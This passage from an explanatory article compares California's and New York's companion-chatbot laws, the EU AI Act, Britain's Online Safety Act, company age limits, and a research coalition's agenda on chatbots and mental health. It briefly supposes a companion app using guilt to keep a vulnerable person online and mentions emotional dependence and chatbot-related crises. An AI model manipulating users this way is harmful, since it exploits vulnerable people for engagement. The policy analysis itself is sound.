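|---|---|---|
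| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| First notice that the chatbot isn't human | If a reasonable person could be misled, and for all known minors | For all users |
| Repeated notice | Every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | Every three hours for all users |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | A protocol for detecting risk and referring users to crisis services |
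| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

California's definition covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, while New York's focuses on systems designed to simulate an ongoing relationship. California's fits the evidence better, because people also form bonds with assistants that were not designed as companions.

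The three-hour interval is hard to justify. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night may never see a repeated notice, even though that habit could be far more troubling than one long session. The crisis protocols seem more valuable. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they have made. That count will measure how often the systems respond, but not how many people they missed or whether anyone got help.

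The European Union's AI Act is broader. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability in ways that cause significant harm. A companion app that uses guilt to keep a vulnerable person online might fall under that ban, but proving significant harm could be difficult. The Act also set August 2026 as the start date for a rule that providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. That rule helps prevent deception, but most people attached to a companion app already know it is an AI.

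Britain has relied on the Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament wrote mainly for social media and search engines. A chatbot that talks privately to one user can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government announced plans to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so these duties would cover material that does this, but they wouldn't cover emotional dependence, which isn't illegal.

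Companies have also set their own limits, mostly by age. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT from age 13, and in September 2025 it introduced controls that let parents set quiet hours and receive an alert if its systems detect signs of acute distress. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behaviour to apply teenage settings to people who hadn't given their real age. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults.

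Protecting children first is reasonable, but age limits would miss much of the problem. The typical patient in both hospital studies of chatbot-related harm was in their late twenties. An age limit can also cut off a teenager who is already attached, so it needs the same care as any other sudden change to a companion chatbot.

### The Coalition's research agenda

Several of these measures have become law before anyone has tested them properly. The AI Psychological Research Coalition wants to speed up the research. Fairplay (2026), an American children's advocacy group, announced the coalition's launch in February, when the coalition's name still included the word "Harms". The coalition held its first conference on 19 and 20 October at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Those who attended included psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups, according to *New org weighs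 AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026).

The press release *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) announced the outcome. SmarterArticles lists the seven areas in which participants agreed that research was urgent:

1. Mental illness, including crises and deaths
2. Thinking and learning
3. Relationships and attachment
4. Identity and the regulation of emotion
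5. Overreliance, including "addictive-like" use
6. Knowledge and information
7. Child and adolescent development

Participants also agreed to share research infrastructure, coordinate funding opportunities and keep a literature review updated as evidence appears. The review could be especially useful because chatbots change faster than journals publish. Policy and public health groups promised to work with psychologists on frameworks for safety testing.

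The Coalition openly combines research with campaigning. The conference's participants included the Social Media Victims Law Center, which helped bring the Garcia lawsuit, and one speaker from a partner organisation declared a "public health emergency". Campaigners can help researchers reach families whom a university would not find. But a group that has announced an emergency may find it harder to publish a result showing little harm, so it would help if its researchers registered their methods and planned analyses in advance.

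The agenda also lists subjects without giving study designs or deadlines. It has no separate heading for the benefits of chatbots or for whether safeguards work, although researchers could study both under the existing headings. A July position paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* on AI in mental health care is more specific. In it, Jake Linardon and 19 co-authors called for trials that compare treatments and for standardised safety tests. The same approach could show whether the three-hour reminders that New York already requires companies to send help anybody.
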